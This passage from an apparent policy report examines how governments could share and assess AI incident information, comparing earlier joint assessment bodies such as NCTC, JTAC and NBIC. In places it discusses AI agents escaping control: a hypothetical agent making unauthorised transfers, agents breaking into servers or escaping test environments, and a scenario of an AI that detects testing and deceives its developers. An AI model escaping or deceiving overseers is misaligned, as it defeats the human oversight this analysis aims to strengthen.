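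In the hypothetical week, the institute could perhaps have told the regulator what it had found, since the result was its own. But the match depended on knowing that "Preview 2" and "build 7" were the same model. Companies tend to share internal names and release plans in confidence, so a promise of confidentiality could leave the institute free to share its findings and still prevent anyone from using them.

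Under section 19 of the British Act, disclosing information to an intelligence service does not breach an obligation of confidence. UK AISI could therefore probably share a company's confidential information with GCHQ despite their agreement. But a company that felt cheated could then stop sending models, so UK AISI could safely do this only about once.

A better remedy is for the institute and the company to agree beforehand on a clause that lets the institute notify named agencies when a result crosses a stated threshold. The company would then know what the institute could share and with whom. Some companies might respond by offering a weaker version of the model or by raising fewer questions they can't already answer. A government that wanted both candid testing and free sharing would eventually have to make testing compulsory, which the June 2026 order in the United States avoided.

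### Reporting to someone who can punish you

Suppose an AI company discovers that its agent broke into a stranger's server. The fine is $20 million, and the company thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone else will find out. It pays $20 million if it reports the break-in, but an average of $2 million if it keeps quiet. To make reporting cheaper through penalties alone, a government would have to add a penalty of more than $180 million for concealment.

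It could instead charge companies only a quarter of the fine, or $5 million, if they report. An extra penalty of just over $30 million for concealment would then be enough. If better logs and more alert victims raised the chance of discovery to one in two, no extra penalty would be needed, because companies that stayed silent would already pay $10 million on average. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their reputation, but these concerns mostly affect the decision in the same way as the fine.

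There is some evidence that this fear matters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO's experts are concerned that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The report's 16 policy options include long-term liability protection. However, companies have an interest in persuading experts that liability deters sharing, since protection from lawsuits is worth money to them whether or not they share anything.

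A complete liability shield would make the decision to report easy, because a company that reported would pay nothing. But that would include a company that had skipped a cheap precaution, as long as it filed the form on time. The owner of the server might lose the right to sue over damage that the company could have prevented. The shield would protect careless companies at their victims' expense, and it could lead to more incidents in the long run.

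Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for a pilot who reports within ten days, but not if the violation was deliberate or criminal or caused an accident. This seems a good model for near-misses at AI companies, but it has the serious drawback that a report without names is hard to match with other information. An AI version would need an intermediary that kept the names of the company and the model to itself and gave analysts a code for each.

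On 12 November, members of the Super Intelligence Force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The vice chair, Emil Michael, also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no decisions or timetable, and that the government's statement didn't make clear whether the legal protection would replace or extend existing law.

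The discussion of legal protection, as described, was about the victims of attacks. A victim has a better claim to protection than a developer whose agent did the damage, though a bank that ignored a known flaw for a year is partly to blame. But most of the delay in the 2026 incidents was on the developers' side. Protecting banks would bring in more reports like the Ohio bank's, but it would not shorten the weeks between when OpenAI recorded the Medicare case and when it sent its email.

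### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The existing protection in the United States comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares "cyber threat indicators" with other companies or the government is exempt from antitrust liability and public-records laws, and keeps its trade secret protection, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act also restricts how regulators can use the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

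It may not fit AI well. An agent's attempt to use a stolen password probably counts as a cyber threat indicator, but the false murder tip in Philadelphia probably doesn't, because it threatened no computer. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

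Under the Act, a company that shares with the government is also generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. The president can set up a second channel at another agency, but the Act expressly rules out the NSA. Yet a company that follows the October practices would send its accounts of control incidents to the NSA and CAISSI. It may then have less protection than one that reports an ordinary hacker to CISA.

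Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. Most recently, a stopgap spending law in September extended the Act to 11 December 2026. Industry groups had warned in July that the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be at risk without an extension, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

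A longer extension has wide support but has been stuck for over a year. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies over speech. The House took another route, putting an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, this version would also add a definition of AI. The Senate has not begun debating its own defence bill because a vote to start failed in July over spending and the war in Iran.

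On 3 December, eight days before the deadline, both the spending law and the defence bill were still pending (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). Some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, and negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap (Jewish Insider, *So much to do, so little time*, 2026). The most likely outcome is probably another short extension. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January. The committee's second most senior Democrat has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

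The two lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Companies apparently didn't share a lot less in the autumn of 2025, which suggests that protection matters less than the industry claimed in its letters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the effect on real sharing as limited, and Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". His view carries some weight because he runs a sharing organisation and would have reason to complain if sharing had fallen. But he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

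This is weaker evidence about AI companies than it looks. Companies could expect Congress to restore the protection soon, and one Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively. Most importantly, they were mostly reporting crimes against themselves, whereas a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent may have to pay for the damage. Nobody has yet tested how such a developer behaves with and without legal protection.

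### Who pays for sharing

Even a lawful and safe exchange takes time. The officer who logged the transfers on Wednesday would have to write up something he considered trivial, consult a lawyer and remove anything that pointed to the source. The joint body would get the credit for any match his entry produced, but he would get the blame if the entry leaked. His agency also defends its budget partly by knowing things that other agencies don't.

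In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), law professors Freeman and Rossi explain why lawmakers so often give several agencies overlapping tasks, and argue that merging the agencies would not solve the resulting problems. OpenAI, a single organization, failed to connect its own early signs before the Hugging Face break-in, which supports their argument. Freeman and Rossi recommend tools such as a legal duty to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking.

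Agencies already do a good deal of this without being told to. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites research that found most policymaking between US agencies is voluntary, meaning neither Congress nor the president formally requires it. But agencies presumably volunteer where they expect to gain something. The officer with the transfers gains nothing by sharing, so he probably needs to have a duty to share.

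Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination required by statute can blur accountability within the executive and weaken the president's control over it. If the law obliges five agencies to agree on a warning and the warning comes too late, each can blame the other four. A duty to make an index entry within two days avoids most of this, because anyone can check which agency missed the deadline.

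GAO has also published eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies, which include defining common outcomes, clarifying roles, pooling resources and putting agreements in writing. They are sensible, and the US arrangements for AI fall short on several of them. For example, the October practices list the agencies companies should notify but don't specify which agency compares the notices. But GAO's practices mainly describe good collaboration, and an agency with no reason to share can follow most of them while still withholding its best information.

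The cheapest incentive may be to reply to each entry an agency shares. The security service, for example, would learn something about its own records from replies such as "matches a company report" or "probably a backup". An agency's budget could also include money specifically for sharing, so that the work didn't compete with the agency's main job.

More money won't quickly make up for lost staff. CISA, which would be at the centre of any exchange about cyberattacks, has lost about a third of its workforce. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts in the year since the Act first expired, and that NIST now adds context to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He blamed both on a shortage of staff and money, not on the law. If he is right, Congress could renew the Act for ten years and companies would still be reporting to an agency that is slow to answer.

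CISA has other problems. Parts of its parent department went without funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, and the nominee to run the agency was still waiting for a Senate vote in December, according to The Rio Times. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had been missing from public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. The existing legal shield for those operators works through CISA, so it would be odd to design a new one without the agency.

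Agencies also compete for new tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* notes that the Commerce Department and the Treasury already have significant roles in AI policy, which would complicate the choice of a lead agency.

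Agencies could give their staff a list of what other agencies need to know, so that junior officers don't have to guess. This would require few people and no new law. In November, CISA gave its staff similar guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

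### Barriers worth keeping

Some barriers to sharing are worth keeping even if they would be easy to remove. An employee of an AI company who calls a government hotline about a dangerous model may be breaking a contract, so he will probably call only if he believes the people who answer will keep his name to themselves. If every agency with a login can read the record of his call, they will all have his report, but his colleagues won't call.

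Paul's amendment shows how distrust of one activity can spread to another. He objects to officials having pressured social media companies, which has little to do with threat data. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials, and Peters has a point. But people who think an agency has misused its contacts with companies will not want it to have more, and limits on the use of information are one of the few things a government can offer them in response.

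A breach reported by the New York Times on 24 November 2026 illustrates the danger of a central store. An intruder had got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public and commercially available information. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, by Volz, Pager and Barnes, says that two people familiar with the matter believed the breach had exposed information at other agencies too. According to the reporters' sources, the intruder reached no classified material.

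Public reports don't establish whether the intruder copied anything, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, and officials have not publicly attributed the breach to anyone. The breach still shows that a system shared between agencies can expose more than one of them at once. The same month, the FBI began investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, which local, state and federal police all use. That database is closer than the breached system to the kind of store that supporters of pooling have in mind.

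Sharing a store increases how much a single break-in can expose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten agencies can log in to the store, and each login independently gives an intruder a 2% chance of getting in during a year. The chance of a break-in is about 18%, and the intruder then has everything. If the agencies keep separate files with the same defences, the chance of at least one break-in is still about 18%, but an intruder typically gets only one agency's files. The expected loss is therefore 2% of the material instead of 18%. A central store might well be better guarded than ten small offices, but it would also attract more skilled intruders.

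A full store of AI warning signs would be an unusually attractive target. It would list unrepaired flaws, describe how agents had escaped from their test environments, and record which companies had been slow to notice. A hostile intelligence service could use it as a manual, and so might an AI agent that gained access to it.

This is a further reason to share only index entries. On this evidence the fourth premise is plausible for an index of that kind, which would require some lawyers, some clearances and a properly staffed CISA. It is much harder to defend for a single store of complete files. The index would still be a security risk. A security adviser quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* observed that access to analysts' searches could reveal the priorities and blind spots of US intelligence. A thief who stole only the index's query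 log would learn which companies the government was worried about and which ones nobody had ever looked up.

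## How earlier joint assessment bodies performed

Even if every agency made the index entries it should, someone would still have to read them together and write down what they meant. Governments have set up standing bodies to do this for terrorism, disease, financial crises and cyberattacks, usually soon after a disaster. These joint assessment bodies differ mainly in four ways: whether they have a legal right to data, whether the agencies that hold the data lend them staff, whether contributors get anything useful in return, and whether anyone has to respond to their assessments. Most of the public evidence about these bodies comes from investigations of their failures, so it is much less useful for judging how often they succeed than for understanding how they fail.

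### What agencies held before September 11

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be coordinating an effort to train terrorists at American flight schools. He addressed the memo to two headquarters units, whose managers didn't see it until after the September 11 attacks. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school there. The Center for Public Integrity cites the 9/11 Commission's view that the FBI might have taken Moussaoui more seriously if the right people had read the Phoenix memo in time.

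The CIA, meanwhile, had learned in early 2000 that one al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put them on a watch list until late August 2001, according to Fox News' *Fast Facts Missed Opportunities*, a summary of the 9/11 Commission's findings. By then the government had lost track of both men, who were later on the plane that hit the Pentagon. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, counts four occasions in 2001 alone when the CIA, the FBI or both could have refocused on the pair.

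The CIA had information about Mihdhar and Hazmi that the FBI needed, so better sharing between the agencies might have helped. The Phoenix memo, often mentioned alongside that case, involved a different failure, because it never had to leave the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* found that the FBI lacked an effective analytical programme and was badly organised for passing information on in time.

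Sending the Phoenix memo to another agency would only have put it in front of other busy people who weren't looking for it. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never worked out the telltale signs of an attack using aircraft. One such sign, the commission suggests, would be possible terrorists learning to fly large jets. Nobody had asked for reports like the Phoenix memo because that sign had never been written down.

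### The National Counterterrorism Center

The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) that would combine foreign and domestic intelligence and also plan operations. Congress created it by law in December 2004 as the government's primary organisation for analysing and integrating terrorism intelligence, except for purely domestic cases, and as its central store of knowledge about known and suspected terrorists.

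NCTC had nearly everything a joint assessment body could need. Many of its staff were on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Two senators who later criticised it said it was the only intelligence agency with access to both law enforcement information and all the intelligence databases. It kept the database that other officials used to compile the watch lists, sent out a daily threat report called "Threats and Threads" and wrote longer assessments for policymakers.

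Five years later, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded his flight to Detroit with explosives. His father had already talked to officials at the US embassy in Nigeria, who recommended putting him on the No Fly List. Intelligence agencies also had several other reports that partly identified him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points at which the government failed. Sorted by the four kinds of failure used earlier, they come out roughly like this:

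| Kind of failure | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1 | The NSA did not pursue possible ways to learn more about him |
| Sharing | 4 | The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attempted attack |
| Sharing and understanding | 1 | Analysts neither connected reports that partly identified him nor made sure that others received them |
| Understanding | 6 | NCTC's watchlisting office filed his record without looking for more information about him |
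| Action | 2 | The State Department did not revoke his visa |

Senior people disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, shared Obama's view that it was mainly a failure to understand. So did the two former chairs of the 9/11 Commission, according to ASIS International's *Mass of Data, Analysis Failures Main Culprits of Christmas Day Attack* (2010). Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, disagreed in an appendix to its report and noted that investigations of September 11 had found some of the same errors.

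The committee's list supports Blair on the main point, but it also shows that information sharing still failed for mundane reasons. One FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. No new law would have fixed that, and a joint body that assumed it had every relevant report might never have noticed that some were missing.

The law had made NCTC responsible for combining terrorism intelligence, but NCTC told the committee that no single body was solely responsible for connecting related intelligence or for failing to do so. Its daily report covered only the most serious threats, and no NCTC office was responsible for examining the rest. Many analysts at NCTC, the CIA and the NSA were focused on what al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen might do inside Yemen. Chambliss and Burr thought overlapping work by several agencies was a valuable check, but no substitute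 for one agency with final responsibility.

Officials repeatedly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands that analysts received, and that other threats had looked more pressing. But some of the missed steps would have taken so little effort that they were worth taking even without hindsight. For example, the consular officer in Nigeria could have searched for a visa using Abdulmutallab's passport number or approximate spellings of his name, and the committee thought this would probably have found it.

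The partial names created a problem similar to that of "build 7" and "Preview 2" in the hypothetical week. Under the rules at the time, the NSA didn't nominate people for the terrorist database if it had only partial identifying information. The committee recommended that NCTC accept incomplete entries and that the CIA send out its most urgent reports within two days.

The main repair was to assign responsibility for pursuing threat leads. By the time the committee published its report, the Director of National Intelligence's office had assigned a team at NCTC to follow them "thoroughly and exhaustively" and suggest what other agencies should do about them, according to the Daily Herald. There was less agreement about giving analysts wider access. A separate review panel, led by the former CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, opposed one of the committee's recommendations to expand access.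 The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* reports that the panel also found several missed chances that "could have increased the odds" of detecting Abdulmutallab.

### Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre

The United Kingdom set up its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) in 2003, a year before NCTC. It is inside the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, and its head reports to MI5's Director General. More than a dozen departments and agencies send staff. JTAC has no separate legal power to demand files, but an analyst on loan from the police can usually search police systems and knows whom to phone, so the files can stay with the agencies that own them.

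JTAC is best known for setting the national terrorism threat level, which now has five steps from "low" to "critical". It sets the level independently of ministers. Police forces and government buildings have security plans that take the level into account, so a change has practical effects even if no minister makes a decision that day.

In late May 2005, JTAC lowered the threat level by one step. On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded the following year that lowering the level had not been unreasonable given the intelligence available. MI5 had come across two of the bombers in an earlier investigation but gave priority to investigating other people.

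One wrong threat level is some evidence against JTAC's forecasting, but it isn't enough to tell whether JTAC is usually right. The level JTAC chose, "substantial", still meant that an attack was a strong possibility. Other governments have set up similar centres, which shows that officials like the design, though they may just like having a simple scale to announce.

### A disease centre with too little data

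The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) is probably the most useful case for AI, because auditors visited it repeatedly and asked the holders of information why they didn't share it. Congress created NBIC in 2007 inside the Department of Homeland Security to detect dangerous outbreaks early by combining information on people, animals, plants, food and the environment. A doctor might see a few odd fevers while a vet saw dead birds, and someone who knew about both would understand the situation better.

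Under the law, member agencies were supposed to send staff and use their best efforts to share information, but an agency became a member only if it chose to sign an agreement. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) found that seven of eleven partner agencies had signed one, but none was sending NBIC raw data, such as the complaints that patients report in emergency rooms. The only partner with a security agreement for data had agreed to supply a single source on food safety and had not started. NBIC officials estimated that over 98% of the data they used came from open sources outside the federal government, mostly news reports.

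Some reasons for this were legal or practical, but many partners didn't see the point of taking part. GAO interviewed officials from 14 parts of those eleven agencies, and 12 of these groups were unsure what NBIC was for or what they would gain from it. Five were wary of sharing data because they feared NBIC would misread it or pass it on without checking. ASIS International's *Biosurveillance Stays Stovepiped* (2010) reports that agencies also worried NBIC would publish their findings before they did or contradict their own analysis. In an exercise, some participants thought that officials in a real crisis would bypass NBIC and call the department's main operations centre.

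NBIC wanted partners to lend it experts, but only two had done so. One of the two didn't replace its experts when their stint ended, partly for lack of money and partly because the agency thought it had gained little, though NBIC thought their help had been immense. This seems a fairly common problem with staff loans, since the borrower gets most of the benefit while the lender is left short-staffed.

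By 2015 NBIC had a budget of $10 million to $13 million a year and a strategic plan, finished five years after Congress created the center. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) surveyed 19 departments and agencies. Five said they shared raw data, three had sent dedicated liaison staff, and two regularly joined the daily call. Since fiscal year 2012, NBIC had only once used its emergency procedure for gathering all its partners at short notice.

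In the 2015 survey, eight of the 11 agencies with major disease-monitoring duties said that NBIC helped them identify outbreaks little or not at all. They usually got the same news sooner from one another. But five of the eight agencies with smaller roles said it helped to a moderate extent, because they had no time to read everything themselves. The agencies with the best data therefore had little reason to share it with NBIC, which was most useful to agencies with little to contribute.

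Data holders also had better reasons for not sharing. The law barred the Food and Drug Administration from sharing some commercial information. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received much of its data from states under agreements that limited further sharing. CDC could release summaries, but removing personal details took so long that some of the information was no longer useful. One agency feared that an early report of disease could damage agricultural trade. A legal right to the data would have helped NBIC with some of these problems, though states might then have given CDC less data.

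Tom Ridge, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that integrated biosurveillance and BioWatch, a network of sensors for airborne pathogens, had made limited progress "at great expense", according to a U.S. House hearing record. Most of the expense must have been BioWatch, because the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) was cheap by federal standards. The more serious objection is that agencies lost time on a centre that mostly gave them information they already had.

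Later evidence was more favorable to NBIC. In GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), officials from 11 of 12 agencies said they used NBIC's products, and several had found them particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when information was scarce. But GAO had chosen agencies that took part in NBIC's work or knew its products, so this was a friendlier group than the one in 2015. NBIC had also obtained summary medical data from the Department of Veterans Affairs and reports of sick and dead wild animals from the Interior Department, but CDC still couldn't share its raw data, and NBIC still had only three liaisons. GAO also found that NBIC lacked clear measures of its own performance, so even its managers couldn't easily tell how well it was doing.

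The three liaisons came from Agriculture, Interior and Veterans Affairs, and two of those departments also supplied the new data. Having a liaison in the joint body may make it easier for a department to share data, or departments that already support the body may send it both people and data.

In 2026 Congress dissolved the Homeland Security office that had housed NBIC. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that the office's functions, money and staff were dispersed within the department. A joint body that its partners would hardly miss has little protection in a reorganisation.

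### The Joint Biosecurity Centre

The UK government announced its Joint Biosecurity Centre in May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and modelled it partly on JTAC. The centre brought together analysts from health, statistics and intelligence to track the virus. It recommended a national alert level from one to five, which the UK's four chief medical officers had to approve. It had no statute of its own and belonged to the health department, alongside the testing and tracing programme.

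The alert level was supposed to guide restrictions, but ministers often acted independently of it. They began easing England's first lockdown while the level was still at four, and the centre recommended lowering it to three only on 19 June. The level returned to four on 21 September. Ministers responded with modest measures, such as closing pubs at ten o'clock, and England's next lockdown began more than six weeks later. On 4 January 2021, the level rose to five and the Prime Minister announced a lockdown.

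This suggests that the number influenced decisions mainly when other evidence supported it. That isn't necessarily a fault, because ministers also had to consider jobs and schools and had other scientific advisers. But it makes the centre's own contribution very hard to measure. The government merged the centre into the UK Health Security Agency in October 2021, after less than 18 months.

### Financial regulators and the duty to answer

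After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and the European Union each created a body to look for dangers that no single regulator would see. Unlike NCTC and NBIC, both bodies have a rule about what happens after they make a recommendation.

In the United States, the heads of the main financial regulators sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary. A Treasury office collects data for the council from regulators and can subpoena financial companies if necessary. The council publishes an annual report on risks. If it formally recommends stricter standards to a regulator, the regulator must either impose those or similar standards or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't.

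In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't agree on new rules for money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed a formal recommendation that November. The commission proposed its own rules the next year and adopted them in 2014, so the council never had to finalize its recommendation. The prospect of having to respond publicly may have helped move the commission, though other officials were also pressing for reform.

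The council has had more trouble with its stronger power, which lets it place a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies. The insurer MetLife sued and won in 2016, and the council had withdrawn the other three decisions by late 2018. Although the council had a right to data, it could only recommend action against many broad risks, not require it. For that reason, GAO concluded in 2016 that Congress should consider whether the council's powers matched its mission.

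The European Systemic Risk Board, which began work at the end of 2010, includes central bankers and supervisors from across the EU. It can request data, usually in summary form, from European and national authorities, but must give reasons if it wants figures on individual firms. It issues warnings and recommendations. Those who receive a recommendation must say what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". The board then grades their replies.

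In November 2016, the European Systemic Risk Board warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In September 2019, it sent formal recommendations to six of them because it thought they still hadn't done enough. The three-year delay suggests that the board's rule requiring recipients to act or explain is a poor model if the aim is speed. But anyone can see which countries the board addressed and how they replied, which is more than the public can see of most intelligence warnings. A government may also have good reasons to ignore a recommendation, and a written explanation helps outsiders judge those reasons.

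### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA started the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan defences and exchange threat information with companies. It is the only one of the seven bodies in which private companies, including AI laboratories, take part directly. Joining and sharing information are both voluntary. Members get early information about attacks and can check their own observations against those of competitors and the government. The collaborative publishes some of the results as joint alerts.

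In January 2025, it issued a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The playbook was also voluntary, and it dealt with cybersecurity more than with agents that misbehave without an attacker.

CISA's outside advisory committee reviewed the collaborative in 2024 and recommended, in broad terms, a clearer focus on operational work and clearer membership rules. Neither that review nor the former CISA head's account in the Oman Observer counts the attacks the collaborative prevented or noticed early, which would be hard to do.

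### Which features seemed to help

| Body | Legal right to data | Staff lent by holders | What contributors get back | Reader who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCTC | Yes | Many | Database of suspects; threat reports | No |
| JTAC | No separate right; staff bring their access | Many | Threat level; reports | Partly, since security plans follow the level |
| NBIC | No; members promise best efforts | Few | Little for the main data holders, more for others | No |
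| Joint Biosecurity Centre | No | Some | Analysis and alert advice | No |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Yes, mainly through a Treasury office | Some; the regulators' heads are members | Joint analysis of risks | Yes, for formal recommendations |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Yes, mostly for summary data | Some | Joint analysis of risks | Yes, for formal recommendations |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | No | Some, including company experts | Early threat information | No |

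Bodies with more of these features have not had clearly better records. NCTC had a legal right to data and plenty of borrowed staff, and it still missed Abdulmutallab. JTAC has no separate right to data and seems to manage without one. Still, joint bodies that can neither demand data nor offer much in return tend to struggle to get it, as NBIC did.

Borrowing staff from other agencies seems worthwhile. It is the main reason JTAC can work without its own right to data, and NBIC obtained new data from two of the departments that had sent liaisons. But NCTC's staff, who brought their data access with them, still needed someone to assign them the lesser threats.

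The evidence for giving contributors something back is somewhat better. GAO's 2015 survey compared partners of the same centre at the same time, so differences between governments or kinds of threat can't explain the result. But it measured satisfaction, and agencies can be satisfied and still miss outbreaks. A duty to respond seems to produce written replies and, in the case of money market funds, perhaps some action, but it can't correct errors in the assessment itself.

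Seven bodies are too few for a statistical comparison to show much about which features matter. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and several of the bodies don't fit a clear yes or no. The bodies also differ in age, budget and the difficulty of their task, any of which could matter more than the features in the table.

The public record also shows failures more fully than successes. Suppose one counterterrorism centre helps stop 45 of 50 plots and another helps stop 5 of 10. If the successes stay secret, the public will see five failures from each, and the centres will look equally bad even though the first misses a tenth of the plots and the second misses half. Secrecy can also protect a bad centre, because officials can always say they have prevented attacks they can't discuss. A fair evaluation would need a reviewer with security clearance who could examine the successes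 and look for warnings that led to nothing.

### How far the record applies to AI

NCTC mostly combined intelligence that government agencies had already collected. The most informative AI warning signs usually arise inside private companies, so an AI centre with full access to every agency's database could still miss them. The financial bodies are a better model here because bank supervisors can inspect a bank's records and question its staff. CDC is also a useful comparison because much of its data comes from states under agreements that restrict sharing, similar to a test institute's agreements with AI developers.

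*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, by Akash Wasil in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, recommends learning from pandemic planning but lists some limits to the comparison. Scientists understand biological agents much better than they understand advanced AI systems. Pandemic threats all involve biological agents, while AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to a system that escapes control. NBIC struggled to serve partners with very different needs, and an AI centre's partners would probably have even less in common.

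NBIC was also slow. It took five years to publish a strategic plan and about two years to get usable data from a partnership with Veterans Affairs. AI companies may replace their leading models several times in that period, so a list of indicators based on this year's coding agents could be out of date before all the agencies had signed the agreement to use it. But agencies found NBIC especially helpful at the start of the pandemic, when little was known. A modest centre that quickly gathers what is known about a new kind of incident might therefore be worth having even if its forecasts are poor.

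Disease centres also benefit from knowing what is normal. One trigger for NBIC's emergency procedure is an "anomalous" level of illness or death, which health agencies can recognise because they have records of ordinary years. For AI, nobody knows how many control incidents happen in an ordinary month, or whether next month's models will make the old figure useless. An AI centre might have to spend its first year or so mostly counting incidents, which would be hard to justify to ministers who wanted warnings.

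Counterterrorism is a closer parallel than disease surveillance in one respect, because terrorists and AI systems may hide deliberately, whereas a virus that escapes detection doesn't do so on purpose. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI system can tell when its developer is testing it, and the testers don't think they could detect a planned deception. The developer could then report its test results honestly and still mislead the government.

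Of the failures of 2009, an AI centre could most easily repeat the concentration on one kind of threat. Analysts then were understandably watching for attacks in Yemen, and they missed the man on his way to Detroit. The US arrangements of June 2026 concentrate, also understandably, on hacking. A centre that took its staff and priorities from those arrangements would probably be good at spotting the next dangerous hacking model, but it could easily give low priority to a report that a model had been deceiving its trainers.

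## How one assessment is written when the agencies disagree

Even when a joint assessment body has every file it asked for, a regulator, a security service and a test institute may read those files differently. Someone then has to turn their opinions into a text that a minister can read in ten minutes. Intelligence services have done this for decades, following much the same steps in Washington and London, though governments in a hurry tend to skip some.

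### From a question to a signed text

For the hypothetical week, a good question would be "Did an AI agent start Friday's transfers without an instruction from any employee?" It has a yes-or-no answer, and somebody may eventually find out which analysts were right. "Is this company's AI dangerous?" would work poorly, because two analysts could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Whether a copy of the agent is still running needs a separate answer.

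The analyst should list the possible explanations before she favours one. An AI agent may have escaped, or an engineer may have made a backup. The password attempt and the transfers may be unrelated. Or a human thief may have stolen the agent's login and used it as cover. The thief is easy to forget because two of the three reports are about AI. If she leaves him off the list, she will mistake signs of a theft for signs of an escape.

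She sorts the evidence only after that, noting which agency each item came from and how well it fits each explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a grid for this in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. He advised analysts to look for evidence against each explanation, since most evidence fits several. Large encrypted transfers, for example, fit an escape, a backup and a theft about equally well. She would learn much more from the name on the account that pays for the rented servers.

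One person writes a draft, and a colleague who had no part in it looks for flaws in it, usually by asking which assumption would overturn the conclusion if it were wrong. In this case, that assumption might be the company's claim that it rents hall 4.

The draft then goes to every agency that contributed, a step called coordination. This catches mistakes. For example, the institute might correct "the model can copy itself" to "the model copied itself in three of ten tests". But coordination also tends to make drafts vague. If the regulator thinks an escape is likely and the security service thinks it unlikely, the easiest wording for both to accept is "an escape cannot be excluded", which would be true whether the risk was high or low.

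When agencies disagree, the assessment can record the dissent. The main text gives the judgment that most agencies hold, and any agency that disagrees explains in its own words what it concludes, why, and ideally what evidence would change its mind.

### How likely, and how sure

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65-35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, so they had agreed on the wording without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

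US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, now ties terms such as "likely" to ranges of probability. So does the probability yardstick that British government analysts use.

| US phrase | US range | UK phrase | UK range |
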